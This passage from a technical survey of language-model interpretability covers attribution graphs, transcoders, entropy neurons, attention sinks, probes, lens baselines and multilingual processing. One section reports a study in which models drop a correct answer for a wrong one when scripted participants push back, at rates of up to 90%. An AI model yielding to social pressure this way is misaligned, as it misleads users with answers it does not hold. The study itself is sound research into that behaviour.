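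One of the paper's example graphs, built with a cross-layer transcoder, has a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80, so about 39% of the influence on the output comes from error nodes. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the scores for the same prompt were 0.37 and 0.78. Part of the improvement comes from shorter paths. On another prompt, paths from embedding to logit averaged 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer transcoders. But a single cross-layer feature may stand for a chain of features that strengthen one another in the original model, and the graph then omits that chain.

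Unusual prompts are harder to trace. When a request for malware was written with scrambled spelling and capital letters, almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what in the request had led the model to refuse.

A low error share doesn't guarantee that the graph matches the model's own computation, since the transcoder may produce the same outputs in a different way. Ameisen and colleagues removed features from the original model and compared the effects on later features with the graph's predictions, finding a rank correlation of 0.72. They also made the same changes in the original model and in the graph's version of it. One layer later, the effects were similar, with a cosine of about 0.8, but the differences grew over further layers.

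#### Graphs in current research

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library that builds these graphs for open-weight models. Users can also set features to chosen values and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) builds a separate graph for each step of a model's written reasoning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) keeps embeddings and error nodes as starting points but traces only the 7,500 most influential features, because larger graphs take too much memory.

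*ADAG* (2026) uses the model's own MLP neurons in place of transcoder features. Its graphs contain only input tokens, neurons and output logits, so they have no nodes for reconstruction errors. The disadvantage is that one neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts. *ADAG* groups neurons with similar roles and has a language model describe each group.

#### Explaining the attention patterns

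Graphs with fixed attention patterns show which information moved between positions, but not why. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses induction to complete "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". In the original graph, strong connections lead from the first "Sally" to the output, but nothing shows that the model attended to that token because it had followed "Aunt".

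Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, add the missing part by splitting attention scores among pairs of features. If the hidden state at each position is a sum of feature vectors vₐ with activations cₐ, the score is

Σₐ Σ_b cₐ c_b (vₐᵀ W_QK v_b)

plus terms for biases and errors. In each pair, a comes from the position doing the attending and b from the possible source. For every connection in the graph, Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes, so that they know which heads' scores to examine.

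On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, Kamath and colleagues found both parts of the induction mechanism, working on concepts as well as tokens. Some heads carry "Aunt" forward to "Sally" because features for first names match features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." Others attend from the second "Aunt" to "Sally", partly because features at "Aunt" match features for names in general and partly because they match features for the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers reduced the "name of an aunt or uncle" features in these heads' keys, the model began to predict common names for aunts instead of "Sally". They had to change 3 to 10% of all heads to do this. Fewer than half as many were enough when the other heads' attention patterns were frozen, which suggests that other heads normally compensate.

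For "Aunt Mary Sue" followed later by "Aunt Mary", the scores also contain a direct match between "Mary" and "the token after Mary", as in the two-layer model. This method explains each attention score separately, but a head's attention to "Sally" also depends on its scores for all the other words in the text, and researchers still have to search those by hand for the ones that matter.

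## What a token reading leaves out

Most token readings multiply a vector by W_U and keep the highest-scoring tokens. The multiplication itself need not lose information, since W_U usually has far more rows than columns and generally maps different hidden states to different logits. But W_U stretches some directions much less than others, and a component can write along a direction that barely changes any token's score. Such an output hardly shows up in a token list, even if it affects the prediction.

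### Directions that hardly move the logits

The singular value decomposition sorts the directions of the residual stream by how strongly W_U stretches them. It gives d perpendicular directions, each with a singular value, which is the length of the change in the logits when the hidden state moves one unit that way. The toy model's W_U has singular values of 3 and 1:

| Unit step | Change to "cat" | Change to "dog" | Change to "sat" | Length of the change |
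|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.71, 0.71) | −0.71 | −0.71 | 2.83 | 3 |
| (0.71, −0.71) | −0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 1 |

A direction with a singular value of zero in W_U would have no effect on the logits. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* reports that in GPT-2 small, the singular values of W_U drop sharply to almost zero around the 755th of 768. One of these near-zero values comes from folding LayerNorm's mean subtraction into W_U. The others must come from training, because a random matrix of this shape stretches all directions about equally. The paper also found more near-zero directions in models trained with dropout, which randomly sets some activations to zero during training.

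Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, examined the singular values of Llama 2's embedding and unembedding matrices, W_E and W_U. In the 13B version, one singular value of W_U is far larger than the rest, and the corresponding direction mostly reflects how common a token is. The other values decline slowly and fall off only at the very end. The spectrum of W_E is similar, but its largest value is only twice the second, and more of its values are fairly large.

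*How Does Attention Help?* (2026) finds about 10 to 30 large singular values in GPT-2's embedding matrix, followed by a flat bulk that resembles random noise. Under the assumptions in *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings* (2026), the variance along successive directions of an embedding follows a power law if token frequencies do.

Researchers don't agree on where the near-zero part of W_U begins. For GPT-2 small, *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* uses the last 12 directions, while Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, use the last 40. They say they looked for a sharp drop in the singular values, but their cutoff is 2.34% of the dimensions in all four of their other models, so they seem to have applied a fixed percentage rather than measured the boundary in each model.

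### Lowering confidence without changing the ranking

Suppose the toy model has a third coordinate, every row of W_U has a zero in that place, and the model ends with RMSNorm. A component that adds (0, 0, 3) after "cat" gives every token a score of zero, so its token list is uninformative. But the component still makes the hidden state longer.

| Hidden state | Root mean square | "cat" | "dog" | "sat" |
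|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.58 | 0.005 | 0.03 | 0.96 |
| (1, 0, 3) | 1.83 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.65 |

The normalization now divides by a number 3.16 times as large, so all the logits shrink by that factor. The ranking stays the same, but the model assigns "sat" a much lower probability. Direct logit attribution keeps the divisor fixed, so it would give the component a score of zero.

Some neurons in the last layer of real models work this way. Researchers noticed neurons in GPT-2 that had long output vectors but little direct effect on the logits. They named them entropy neurons because these neurons change the entropy of the prediction, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the tokens. Weight decay penalizes long vectors, so a model would be unlikely to keep these neurons if they did nothing.

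*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* tested whether entropy neurons act through the normalization. The experiment replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in loss on 25,600 tokens, once with the normalization responding as usual and once with its divisor fixed. Fixing the divisor made no significant difference for 100 random neurons, but it removed much of the effect on loss for six entropy neurons in GPT-2 small. These six neurons wrote almost entirely along the directions that W_U ignores.

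About 80% of the effect ran through the normalization in GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only about 40% did in Pythia and Gemma.

These neurons seem to protect the model from confident mistakes. One of them, neuron 2378 in GPT-2 small's last layer, slightly increases the loss when the model is right but prevents very large losses when it is confidently wrong. It is also active on repeated text, where induction heads make the model very confident. When the researchers held its activation down to its earlier average during the second copy of a 100-token passage, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%.

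*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* provides a separate check by fine-tuning GPT-2 Medium so that a fixed linear map could replace each normalization. Removing the three strongest entropy neurons from this model no longer affected the loss. These neurons also became weaker in a comparison model that had the same fine-tuning but kept ordinary LayerNorm, so part of the change came from the fine-tuning itself.

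#### Entropy neurons in newer models

Tighidet and colleagues found entropy neurons in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. In Llama-3-8B, these neurons have shorter output vectors than other neurons do, so length isn't a reliable way to find them. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and found eight entropy neurons shared by both, with very similar weights.

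The role of entropy neurons in newer models is less certain. Tighidet and colleagues think these neurons limit how much a model copies from its prompt. In one test, the prompt contains the false statement that Kentucky's official language is Japanese, followed by a question asking what it is. Phi-1.5 normally answers "English", but without its entropy neurons it answers "Japanese".

Replacing the neurons' activations with their averages changed where the answer came from in only 0.1 to 1% of prompts. In Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B, 7 to 9% of random sets of neurons had at least as large an effect, so the evidence is weak for these two models and suggestive for the others.

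#### Neurons that shift the whole vocabulary

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* also describes token frequency neurons, which raise or lower every logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. One in Pythia 410M promotes rare tokens and suppresses common ones. The model otherwise predicts common tokens too often, so this moves its prediction closer to the overall token frequencies. Applying W_U to the neuron's output gives a score for each token, but the top of the ranked list would contain only a few rare tokens, and nothing in the list would indicate that the neuron adjusts the model's confidence.

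### Deciding between close candidates

Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, tested whether the smallest singular directions matter only through the normalization. In ten Pythia, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models, he replaced the final hidden state's component along the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values with its average over other texts, keeping the normalization's divisor fixed. For comparison, he made changes of the same length along random directions.

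As expected, the first kind of change moved the logits less, but on average it changed the predicted probabilities and the loss several times as much.

The toy model shows how this can happen. After "sat", the hidden state is (−1, −1), and "cat" and "dog" each have a probability of 0.50. Leaving normalization aside, we can compare two changes of equal length:

| Change to the hidden state | Length of the logit change | "cat" | "dog" | "sat" |
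|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 2.12 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| (0.5, −0.5) | 0.71 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.003 |

The second change moves the logits only a third as far, but it breaks the tie. Every token in the vocabulary counts equally toward the length of a logit change, while the prediction depends mostly on differences between the few most likely tokens. In Xu's models, the smallest directions contained several times their proportional share of the difference between the top two tokens.

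This is mostly because likely tokens tend to be common ones, and common tokens differ from each other along these directions. *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings* (2026) similarly found that the logits of frequent tokens in Qwen-2.5, Mistral and Llama-3.1 models depended most on the directions at the two ends of the spectrum.

The smallest directions changed the prediction more than random ones did in only 47 to 68% of texts, and a tenth of the texts accounted for most of the extra loss. These were mainly texts where the top two candidate tokens differed strongly along those directions.

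Xu's results don't necessarily conflict with those on entropy neurons. His band covers 5% of the directions, while *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* used about 1% for Llama 2 7B. He also did not test GPT-2, where the last dozen singular values are almost zero. The directions with the smallest singular values may act only through the normalization, while those just above them may help decide between tokens with nearly equal scores. That would also fit the Pythia models, in which more than half of the entropy neurons' effect did not depend on the normalization.

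A small effect on the logits is not a good reason to ignore a component. Xu also compressed W_U by removing its smallest singular directions, which increased the loss more than removing the same number of random directions did.

### Giving attention somewhere to go

Directions that have little effect on W_U's output can also carry signals between layers. Cancedda calls the 5% with the least effect dark, by analogy with dark matter. He found that in Llama 2 they mainly support attention sinks, although he had expected models to use them to store long-range information about a text without disturbing the next prediction.

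An attention sink is a token that receives a lot of attention although its content is rarely relevant. Sinks are useful because softmax makes a head's attention weights add up to 1, even when no earlier token is relevant. The head can then put most of its attention on the beginning-of-text marker. Whatever it copies from there should affect the next prediction as little as possible, so a dark vector suits this position.

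In Llama 2 13B, the fourth layer's MLP writes a very long and almost completely dark vector at the beginning-of-sequence token. This vector stays in the residual stream until the last few layers, which erase it and write the prediction for the first word. Cancedda filtered this MLP's output by keeping only the directions with the largest singular values. The loss remained high until he also included the 5% with the smallest singular values.

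Two further experiments tested whether the dark directions matter mainly at the opening marker:

1. He exchanged the filtered part of each hidden state with the same part from another text. The opening marker has the same hidden state in every text, so this changed every position except that one. Exchanging the dark directions no longer caused a jump in the loss.
2. He filtered only the hidden state at the opening marker. The jump came back.

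As long as the dark directions were kept, removing the next 25% of directions after layer 12, counting up from the dark ones, raised the loss only from 2.47 to 2.74.

Cancedda studied only Llama 2 models without instruction tuning, and notes that other models may create sinks differently or not need them. Even within this family, the 70B model builds its sink vector in two steps, at different layers. Other tokens that attract a lot of attention had hidden states with an unusually large dark part in the upper layers, but he couldn't determine whether they were sinks too.

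*Attention Sinks* describes another function, in which sinks attract attention from a sequence of tokens and then tag those tokens with a common direction. This tag keeps track of information about the text and need not correspond to any vocabulary entry.

### Recoverable, readable and used

Token lists can also omit information along directions that W_U reads well. To describe what a hidden state contains, we need to distinguish three properties of information. Information is recoverable if some decoder, however complicated, can extract it. It is readable in tokens if it appears as a recognizable word near the top of a list. The model uses it if changing it would change what the model does. Readable information is always recoverable, but otherwise information can have one of these properties without another.

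| Information | Recoverable | Readable in tokens | Used |
|---|---|---|---|
| The position of the first "John" in GPT-2's name circuit | Yes | No | Yes |
| An entropy neuron's output in GPT-2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| The language's name while Claude Sonnet 4.5 continues a Spanish passage | Yes | Yes | Apparently not |

Researchers often use linear probes to find out what information can be recovered. *What do your logits know?* cites probes that recovered facts, the syntactic structure of sentences, and the correct answers to questions a model got wrong. The paper stresses that a successful probe shows only that the information is available. To show that the model uses it, researchers have to intervene.

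#### Comparing hidden states, lenses and logits

*What do your logits know?* gave three vision-language models pictures of three to ten simple objects and asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether the picture contained a blue sphere. Linear probes then tried to recover details of the picture from the hidden states, from tuned lens readings and from the largest final logits. The results for Qwen3-VL-8B include:

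| Input to the probe | Color of the object in question | Shape of the object in question | Average error in counting the other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the best layer | 85% | 100% | 0.60 |
| Tuned lens scores for "Yes" and "No" at every layer | 62% | 93% | 1.13 |
| Final logits of "Yes" and "No" | 14% | 37% | 1.78 |
| The roughly 70 largest final logits | 85% | 98% | 1.27 |
| The roughly 500 to 600 largest final logits | 85% | 100% | 0.84 |
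| Baseline | 12% | 33% | 2.00 |

The final logits of "Yes" and "No" contain almost no information about the object's color, but about 70 logits contain as much as the best hidden state. Information about the other objects, which is irrelevant to the question, is harder to recover from the logits. A similar number of tuned lens scores worked less well than the 70 logits for recovering the object's color but slightly better for counting the other objects.

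A probe could also identify the color from only the final logits of the 10 to 13 spellings of "yes" and "no". It was right 36% of the time, three times the baseline. Some of the 70 tokens might be color words, which would let someone read the color directly, but none of these spellings names a color. The information is in small differences between their scores, which someone who looks only at the tokens would miss.

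#### From the logits back to the hidden state

With all V probabilities at full precision, one can usually recover the whole normalized hidden state. The probabilities give the differences between logits, which are linear functions of the state. In the toy model without normalization, the logit of "sat" after "cat" is 3 higher than that of "cat" and 2 higher than that of "dog". Subtracting the rows of W_U gives two equations:

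3h₁ + 2h₂ = 3

2h₁ + 3h₂ = 2

The only solution is h = (1, 0), the hidden state we started with.

*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) uses this relationship to compress a model's output into d numbers without losing information, provided the matrix of these equations has full rank. Small singular values make the recovered hidden state less accurate. Along a direction with a singular value of 0.01, an error of 0.001 in the logits becomes an error of 0.1 in the hidden state.

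### Recovering the exact input text

Hidden states preserve even more than these probes tested. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different texts almost never give a transformer the same hidden state. This is surprising because some parts of a transformer discard information. For example, normalization discards a vector's length.

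*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) summarizes the proof. For two fixed texts, the final hidden state at the last token is a real-analytic function of the model's weights, meaning a power series describes it around every point. The squared distance between the two states is then real-analytic too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set that random weights have probability zero of landing in. For example, the polynomial x² − 1 is zero only at 1 and −1, so a random real number is almost surely not a root.

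A single choice of weights that gives the two texts different states is enough to rule out the first case. The context window is finite, so there are finitely many pairs of texts, and random initial weights almost surely give different states to the two texts in every pair. Nikolaou and colleagues also prove that training preserves this property. In billions of comparisons on six language models, they found no two texts with the same hidden state. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* sketches how to extend the proof from hidden states to the model's output probabilities.

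The proof doesn't give a practical way to find the text. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that for GPT-2 there is a single correct answer, and the difficulty is computing it efficiently. There are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token texts in GPT-2's vocabulary. But if we have the hidden state at every position, we can recover the tokens in order, because each state depends only on the tokens up to that point. Each token then has only 50,257 candidates, so ten tokens take at most about 500,000 trials. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SIPIT, reconstructs the exact text in time linear in its length.

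This is the strongest possible result about what can be recovered from a hidden state, but it shows little about what a model represents. An untrained model with random weights preserves its input just as exactly. The proof also doesn't guarantee that different texts produce hidden states that are far apart. The states might differ by amounts too small to affect any later layer, in which case a decoder could tell the texts apart even though the difference had no effect on the model's output.

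## Testing whether a token label is right

People can find a theme in almost any list of top tokens, even one from a random vector. Researchers therefore need evidence that would be unlikely if the label were wrong. The easiest test is a comparison with a baseline. Interventions give stronger evidence, but even a successful one may fit several explanations of the same tokens.

### Baselines

The token list for a random direction of the same length shows how good a list can look by chance, if the people judging the lists don't know which ones came from random directions.

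An untrained copy of the model is a useful baseline for trained decoders, such as probes and activation oracles, because a powerful decoder may recover facts about the text even from a model that has learned nothing. For the logit lens, one can keep the trained W_E and W_U and randomize only the layers between them. In a tied model, the lens might still show the input token even with those layers randomized.

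Probes can also memorize their training examples. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* trained probes to predict how often a letter occurs in a word, and a probe could have memorized each word's count. The paper therefore tested the probes on words that were not in the training set. It argues that this makes it unnecessary to run another common check, which trains a probe to predict arbitrary labels.

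The best comparison for a claim about a particular word is a wrong word of the same kind. A question about capitals probably raises the logits of many capitals, so finding the right one near the top isn't enough to support the claim. *MicroLens* made this comparison on 258 questions that Gemma-3-4B-it answered correctly after reasoning step by step. It counted an answer as readable if a lens ranked it first at any layer and any token before the written reasoning began. A 40-token question gives 1,360 combinations of layer and token in a 34-layer model, so some matches could occur by chance.

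| Question | Right answer, logit lens | Right answer, Jacobian lens | Plausible wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | 89% | 92% | At most 5% |
| Two linked facts | 39% | 43% | At most 5% |
| Deduction or keeping track of changes | 53% | 63% | At most 5% |
| Ordering objects from clues | 7% | 5% | 16–20% |

For ordering puzzles, wrong answers ranked first more often than right ones did (last column), so these results don't support the idea that the model sometimes reaches the answer early. When a question had several wrong answers, *MicroLens* used the highest-ranking one, which makes the control stricter.

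### Fixing the words and layers in advance

Researchers who try many words, layers and positions can end up reporting the combination that happened to work best. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) limited this risk by registering their choices before they ran their tests.

Ni and Zou studied models that change an answer under social pressure. A model is first asked for the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is, and answers "Madrid". Three scripted participants then claim that the answer is "Rome", and the model answers again. They wanted to know whether a model that switches to "Rome" still represents "Spain", which nobody has mentioned.

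They read the hidden state just before the second answer and checked whether "Spain" was among the top 100 tokens. They also checked for a control country, which came from another fact of the same kind and did not appear in the conversation. The score is the fraction of readings with "Spain" in the top 100 minus the fraction with the control country there. If "Spain" appears in 30% of readings and the control country in 5%, the score is 0.25.

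To choose the layers, Ni and Zou used a separate set of facts with different intermediate answers. For Qwen3.5-4B, they excluded the final layer and kept every other layer where the score was at least 0.5 when the model answered correctly on its own. This gave layers 23 to 30 of 32.

| Model | Switched to the wrong answer | Score, Jacobian lens | Score, logit lens | Jacobian lens, earlier answer hidden |
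|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 25% | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90% | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

The scores cover only questions on which the model switched. The control country shows that an arbitrary country would not have ranked as high. But the model's earlier answer was still in the text, so the model could have worked backward from "Madrid" to "Spain". The last column gives the scores with that answer hidden. All four models still represented the country, so they can derive it from the question alone. Hiding the answer also made Qwen3.5-4B switch on 89% of questions instead of 8%, so its two scores come from largely different questions.

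Even with preregistration, the result depended on the choice of cutoff. Ni and Zou had planned to use the top 10 tokens, but no layers qualified on the first set of facts, so they changed the cutoff to 100 before testing. With a cutoff of 10, the score would have been 0.12 for Qwen3.5-4B and zero for the other models.

For Qwen3.6-27B and Llama, they also chose layers where the Jacobian lens had already done better than the logit lens. The comparison is fairer for Gemma, whose layers they chose without looking at the logit lens. But when they compared ranks without a cutoff, the Jacobian lens's advantage disappeared in Qwen3.6-27B and slightly reversed in Gemma. The logit lens also ranked the country above the control, but mostly outside the top 100.

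A low score is hard to interpret without a case where the answer is known. Ni and Zou first tried to read the model's preferred letter on multiple-choice questions. To check the method, they told the model to report a letter other than its own choice. The method ranked the model's own letter first in none of 1,000 cases, so they stopped using it. In a similar check of the final method, they told models to state a given answer, whatever their own answer was. The score for the original country fell to 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and to 0.04 or less in the others, perhaps because a model that has been told what to write doesn't need to work out its own answer. A score near zero therefore doesn't show that the other participants persuaded the model.

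### Changing the direction

A baseline can show that a word is readable from a direction more clearly than chance would explain, but not that the model uses that direction. To test whether it does, researchers add, remove or swap the direction and run the remaining layers again, since later components may erase the change or compensate for it.

A test of a token label should predict an effect other than the model outputting that token. In *MicroLens*, pushing the hidden state at the last token along a word's row of W_U made that word the top prediction for at least 90% of items, starting from layer 6 to 8. This would work even if the model hadn't represented the word before. A better test is to replace the "Texas" direction with the "California" direction in the hidden state while the model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. If the answer changes from "Austin"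 to "Sacramento", the model must have used the state to find the capital.

At the city's token in layer 21, this kind of swap produced the new capital in 92% of 40 pairs, while random changes never did. "Texas" is also readable at the last token from layer 23 onward, but swapping it there produced the new capital in at most 8% of pairs, and in the Dallas question it made the model answer "California". "Texas" is a correct label in both places, but changing it affects the model's choice of capital only at the city's token.

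A swap can fail even when the model uses the information, because the swapped direction may be the wrong one. When *MicroLens* swapped one word's direction for another's in antonym questions, the answer changed in at most 6% of cases. Replacing the whole hidden state at the word with the state for another word changed the answer in 80%. In an early layer, the Jacobian lens ranked these words only about 200th at their own positions, so the information was present but mostly in other directions.

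The size of the change matters too, because a large enough change in any direction will disturb the output. Ni and Zou added several directions of equal length to the hidden states of models that had switched to the wrong answer, and counted how often the original answer returned:

| Direction added | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| The original country | 41% | 19% |
| A control country | 8% | 9% |
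| A random direction | 6% | 5% |

The direction for the original answer restored that answer in 66 to 98% of cases across the four models, so the procedure works. But the direction for the original country had no effect in Gemma or Llama, even though "Spain" was about as readable in Gemma as in Qwen3.6-27B. Ni and Zou picked the most effective length after seeing the results, so the percentages in the table are probably somewhat too high.

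### Causal basis extraction

Belrose and colleagues developed a test for a whole lens instead of a single word. They wanted to know whether the directions that affect a tuned lens's output also affect the model's. To erase a direction v from a hidden state, they replace the state's component along v with its average over many texts. If f is the lens, the influence of v is

σ(v) = average of D(f(h) ‖ f(h with v erased))

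where D is the KL divergence. In the toy model, the average of each coordinate is 0 if the three tokens are equally common. Erasing the first coordinate at "cat" turns (1, 0) into (0, 0), which gives every token a probability of one third and changes the prediction by 0.83 bits. Erasing the second coordinate at "cat" changes nothing.

Causal basis extraction then works as follows:

1. Search for the unit vector with the greatest influence on the lens.
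2. Search for the most influential vector perpendicular to all those found so far, and repeat.
3. Erase each of these vectors from the model's own hidden states at the same layer, run the remaining layers, and measure how much the final prediction changes.

At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the rank correlation between a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model was 0.89. Belrose and colleagues found no direction that strongly affected the lens but hardly affected the model. The model was somewhat more sensitive than the lens, and even the directions that affected the lens least changed the model's predictions a little.

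The lens and the model can respond differently even when the sizes of their responses are correlated. Erasing a direction might make "dog" less likely in the lens but "cat" less likely in the model by the same amount. In a second test, Belrose and colleagues replaced the part of a hidden state along the ten most influential directions with the same part of a hidden state from another text. They compared the resulting changes in log-probabilities in the lens and in the model, using a cosine similarity that gives more weight to likely tokens. In Pythia 160M, the changes were more similar in later layers, and in every layer they were somewhat more similar for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

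These results are good evidence that the tuned lens reads directions the model uses, but they don't show when the model uses them. If a lens turns "Mars" into "red" and later layers do the same, erasing the "Mars" direction will affect the lens's output and the model's output in the same way, even though the lens gives the wrong label for the current layer. The method also needs a separate search for each direction, so it takes a lot of computation in wide models.

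### Readings and swaps in looped transformers

Labels are easier to test in a model whose correct intermediate steps are known. In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) trained small transformers that run the same three layers repeatedly. The models had to follow a series of relations from one entity to the next. Training rewarded only the correct final entity. Every entity has its own token, so the researchers knew which token the lens should show after each step.

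In one of their two designs, the logit lens at the answer position gave the correct entity after every pass they tested, even on chains longer than those in training. They then replaced the hidden state at that position with the state from another chain. If the state holds the current entity, the model should apply the original chain's next relation to the other chain's entity. For example, if the original chain has reached "Japan" and its next relation is "capital of", swapping in the state from a chain that has reached "France" should make the model output "Paris".

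The output matched this prediction in 100% of cases at the fifth relation and 95.2% at the fourteenth, although the training chains had at most 11 relations. The original next entity never appeared. The test is demanding because neither chain alone would usually lead to the predicted entity. But swapping the whole state also transfers everything else in it, so the test doesn't isolate the direction for the entity.

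In the second design, a label could remain correct after the state was no longer useful. After further passes, the logit lens still identified an entity in 96.9% of cases, but a score for the next step fell from 0.650 to 0.038. Liang and colleagues raised the score to 0.698 by adding the average difference between new and old states to the old states.

A similar result appeared in the first design, where each relation's hidden state changes after the model uses it. Giving a relation its used state too early reduced accuracy on that step to 9.4%. Adding the average difference between unused and used states restored accuracy to 93.8%, while adding a random direction of the same length left it at 9.4%. A lens that shows only the entity's name would miss such a difference, even though it determines whether the model can take the next step. These models are only 256 dimensions wide and solve artificial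 tasks, so the same distinction may be harder to find in a large language model.

### Do multilingual models work in English?

Even a reading that appears reliably across many prompts can have several explanations. In *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues gave Llama 2 models four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by a fifth French word such as "fleur". The correct answer was the Chinese word for "flower", but in the middle layers the logit lens gave the English word a higher probability than the Chinese one.

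About 90% of Llama 2's training data is English and 0.13% is Chinese. Wendler and colleagues chose 139 Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations, so that they could compare the two probabilities directly. The 70B model went through three phases:

| Layers | Entropy of the lens's prediction | Token energy | More likely word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | About 14 bits | About 20% | Neither |
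| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | About 20% | English |
| 71–80 | Low | Rises to 30% | Chinese |

The early predictions are almost uniform, because their entropy is close to the maximum of about 15 bits for 32,000 tokens. Token energy measures how closely a hidden state lines up with the rows of W_U, compared with how closely those rows line up with each other.

Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because it could skip an English step and show the Chinese answer early. At least three explanations fit the logit lens's readings:

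- The model translates the French word into English, works with the English word, and translates the result into Chinese.
- The model works with concepts that all languages share, and these lie closer to the output rows of English words.
- The lens favors frequent tokens, and most frequent tokens are English.

#### What frequency can explain

The logit lens can be biased, but a general bias toward frequent tokens would put words like "the" at the top of every list, not the right translation of each word, such as "flower" for "fleur". Frequency could still explain why "flower" ranks above its Chinese equivalent when a hidden state gives both high logits. Subtracting each token's average logit over unrelated prompts could test this.

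The tokenizer can also make a hidden state look more English than it is, because a lens can only show words that have their own tokens. When the task was only to repeat a Chinese word, the Chinese token became likely as early as the English one. In German, French and Russian, where many of the test words take several tokens, the English token became likely first even on this task.

#### Shared concepts

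Wendler and colleagues prefer the explanation based on shared concepts. For example, suppose that one coordinate represents the concept of a flower and another represents the language. The output row for "flower" is (2, 1), and the row for the Chinese word is (1, −1). The hidden state (1, 0) contains the concept but no language, yet its logits are 2 for "flower" and 1 for the Chinese word. If a later layer adds (0, −1), the logits become 1 and 2, so the top token changes from "flower" to the Chinese word without any translation from English.

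The main evidence for abstract concepts in the middle layers is the low token energy there. Most of a hidden state in these layers lies in directions that have little to do with the next token. This leaves room for abstract concepts but doesn't show that these directions contain them. The directions could also hold information about the context or the next steps of the calculation.

*Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024) takes the hidden state from a prompt that translates a word from German into Italian and inserts it into a prompt that translates a different word from French into Chinese. The paper concludes that the model represents concepts separately from languages. The result is evidence that the state isn't tied to one output language, but the same result could occur if the state represented an English word and later layers translated it.

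#### Separating language from content

In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) tested language and content separately in Gemma-3-4B, a 34-layer model. They chose texts that the model translates well in one direction and badly in another. They then copied the hidden state at the end of the successful prompt into the unsuccessful prompt, one layer at a time. As controls, they used the state from a different text and the average state over many texts.

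In six comparisons, the successful prompt asked for English and the other prompt asked for a different language. Copying the state abruptly began to make the model write English between layers 15 and 16. Between those layers, a score for overlap with the correct English translation rose from 8.0 to 28.5 with a state from the same text, and from 7.8 to 28.5 with a state from a different text. The average state worked at least as well, so the copied state specified the output language but no particular content.

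Content began to transfer at layer 17. On reading-comprehension questions, copying the state from the same question in another language gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. A state from a different question gave 26%, about the same as guessing. When the successful prompt asked for a language other than English, the choice of language transferred only around layer 24.

These experiments don't rely on a lens, so a lens's bias toward frequent tokens can't explain their results. Qian and Scherrer conclude that the model first defaults to English, then adds the content, and only later settles on another language. However, in the six English comparisons, the copied states came from prompts that asked for English, so the signal at layer 16 may be that request rather than a default. Other languages transfer later, which fits a default better, but the content at layer 17 could still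 be an English word or a shared concept.

Words that share one English translation could help to separate these two explanations. French "savoir" and "connaître" both mean "to know", but German distinguishes them as "wissen" and "kennen". If the middle layers kept only the English word, their state alone wouldn't determine which German verb to use. The test would also have to prevent later layers from attending to the French word.

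Models may differ in whether they think in English. *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) suggests that larger models may do more of their processing in separate language subspaces. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) looks for signs of 13 languages in the hidden states instead of comparing English with one other language. It adds up the probabilities of synonyms and ignores values below 0.1 to reduce false matches. Until an experiment distinguishes an English word from the concept it expresses, it is safer to say that the lens shows English words than that the model thinks in English.

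### A checklist for published labels

These questions help in judging a claim that a direction means a given word:

1. Did the researchers choose the word, layers and positions before seeing the results?
2. How often does a wrong word of the same kind rank as high in the same place?
3. Does the method find the word in cases where the researchers already know that the model uses it? If not, a low rank means little.
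4. Does the result hold with a different cutoff, a different lens and new examples?
5. Did changing the direction alter an output other than the word itself, and did the researchers predict that output?
6. Did an equally large change along a control word's direction have a smaller effect?
7. Could the lens, the tokenizer or the wording of the prompt produce the same reading?
8. Does the claim go beyond the models, layers and positions in the tests?
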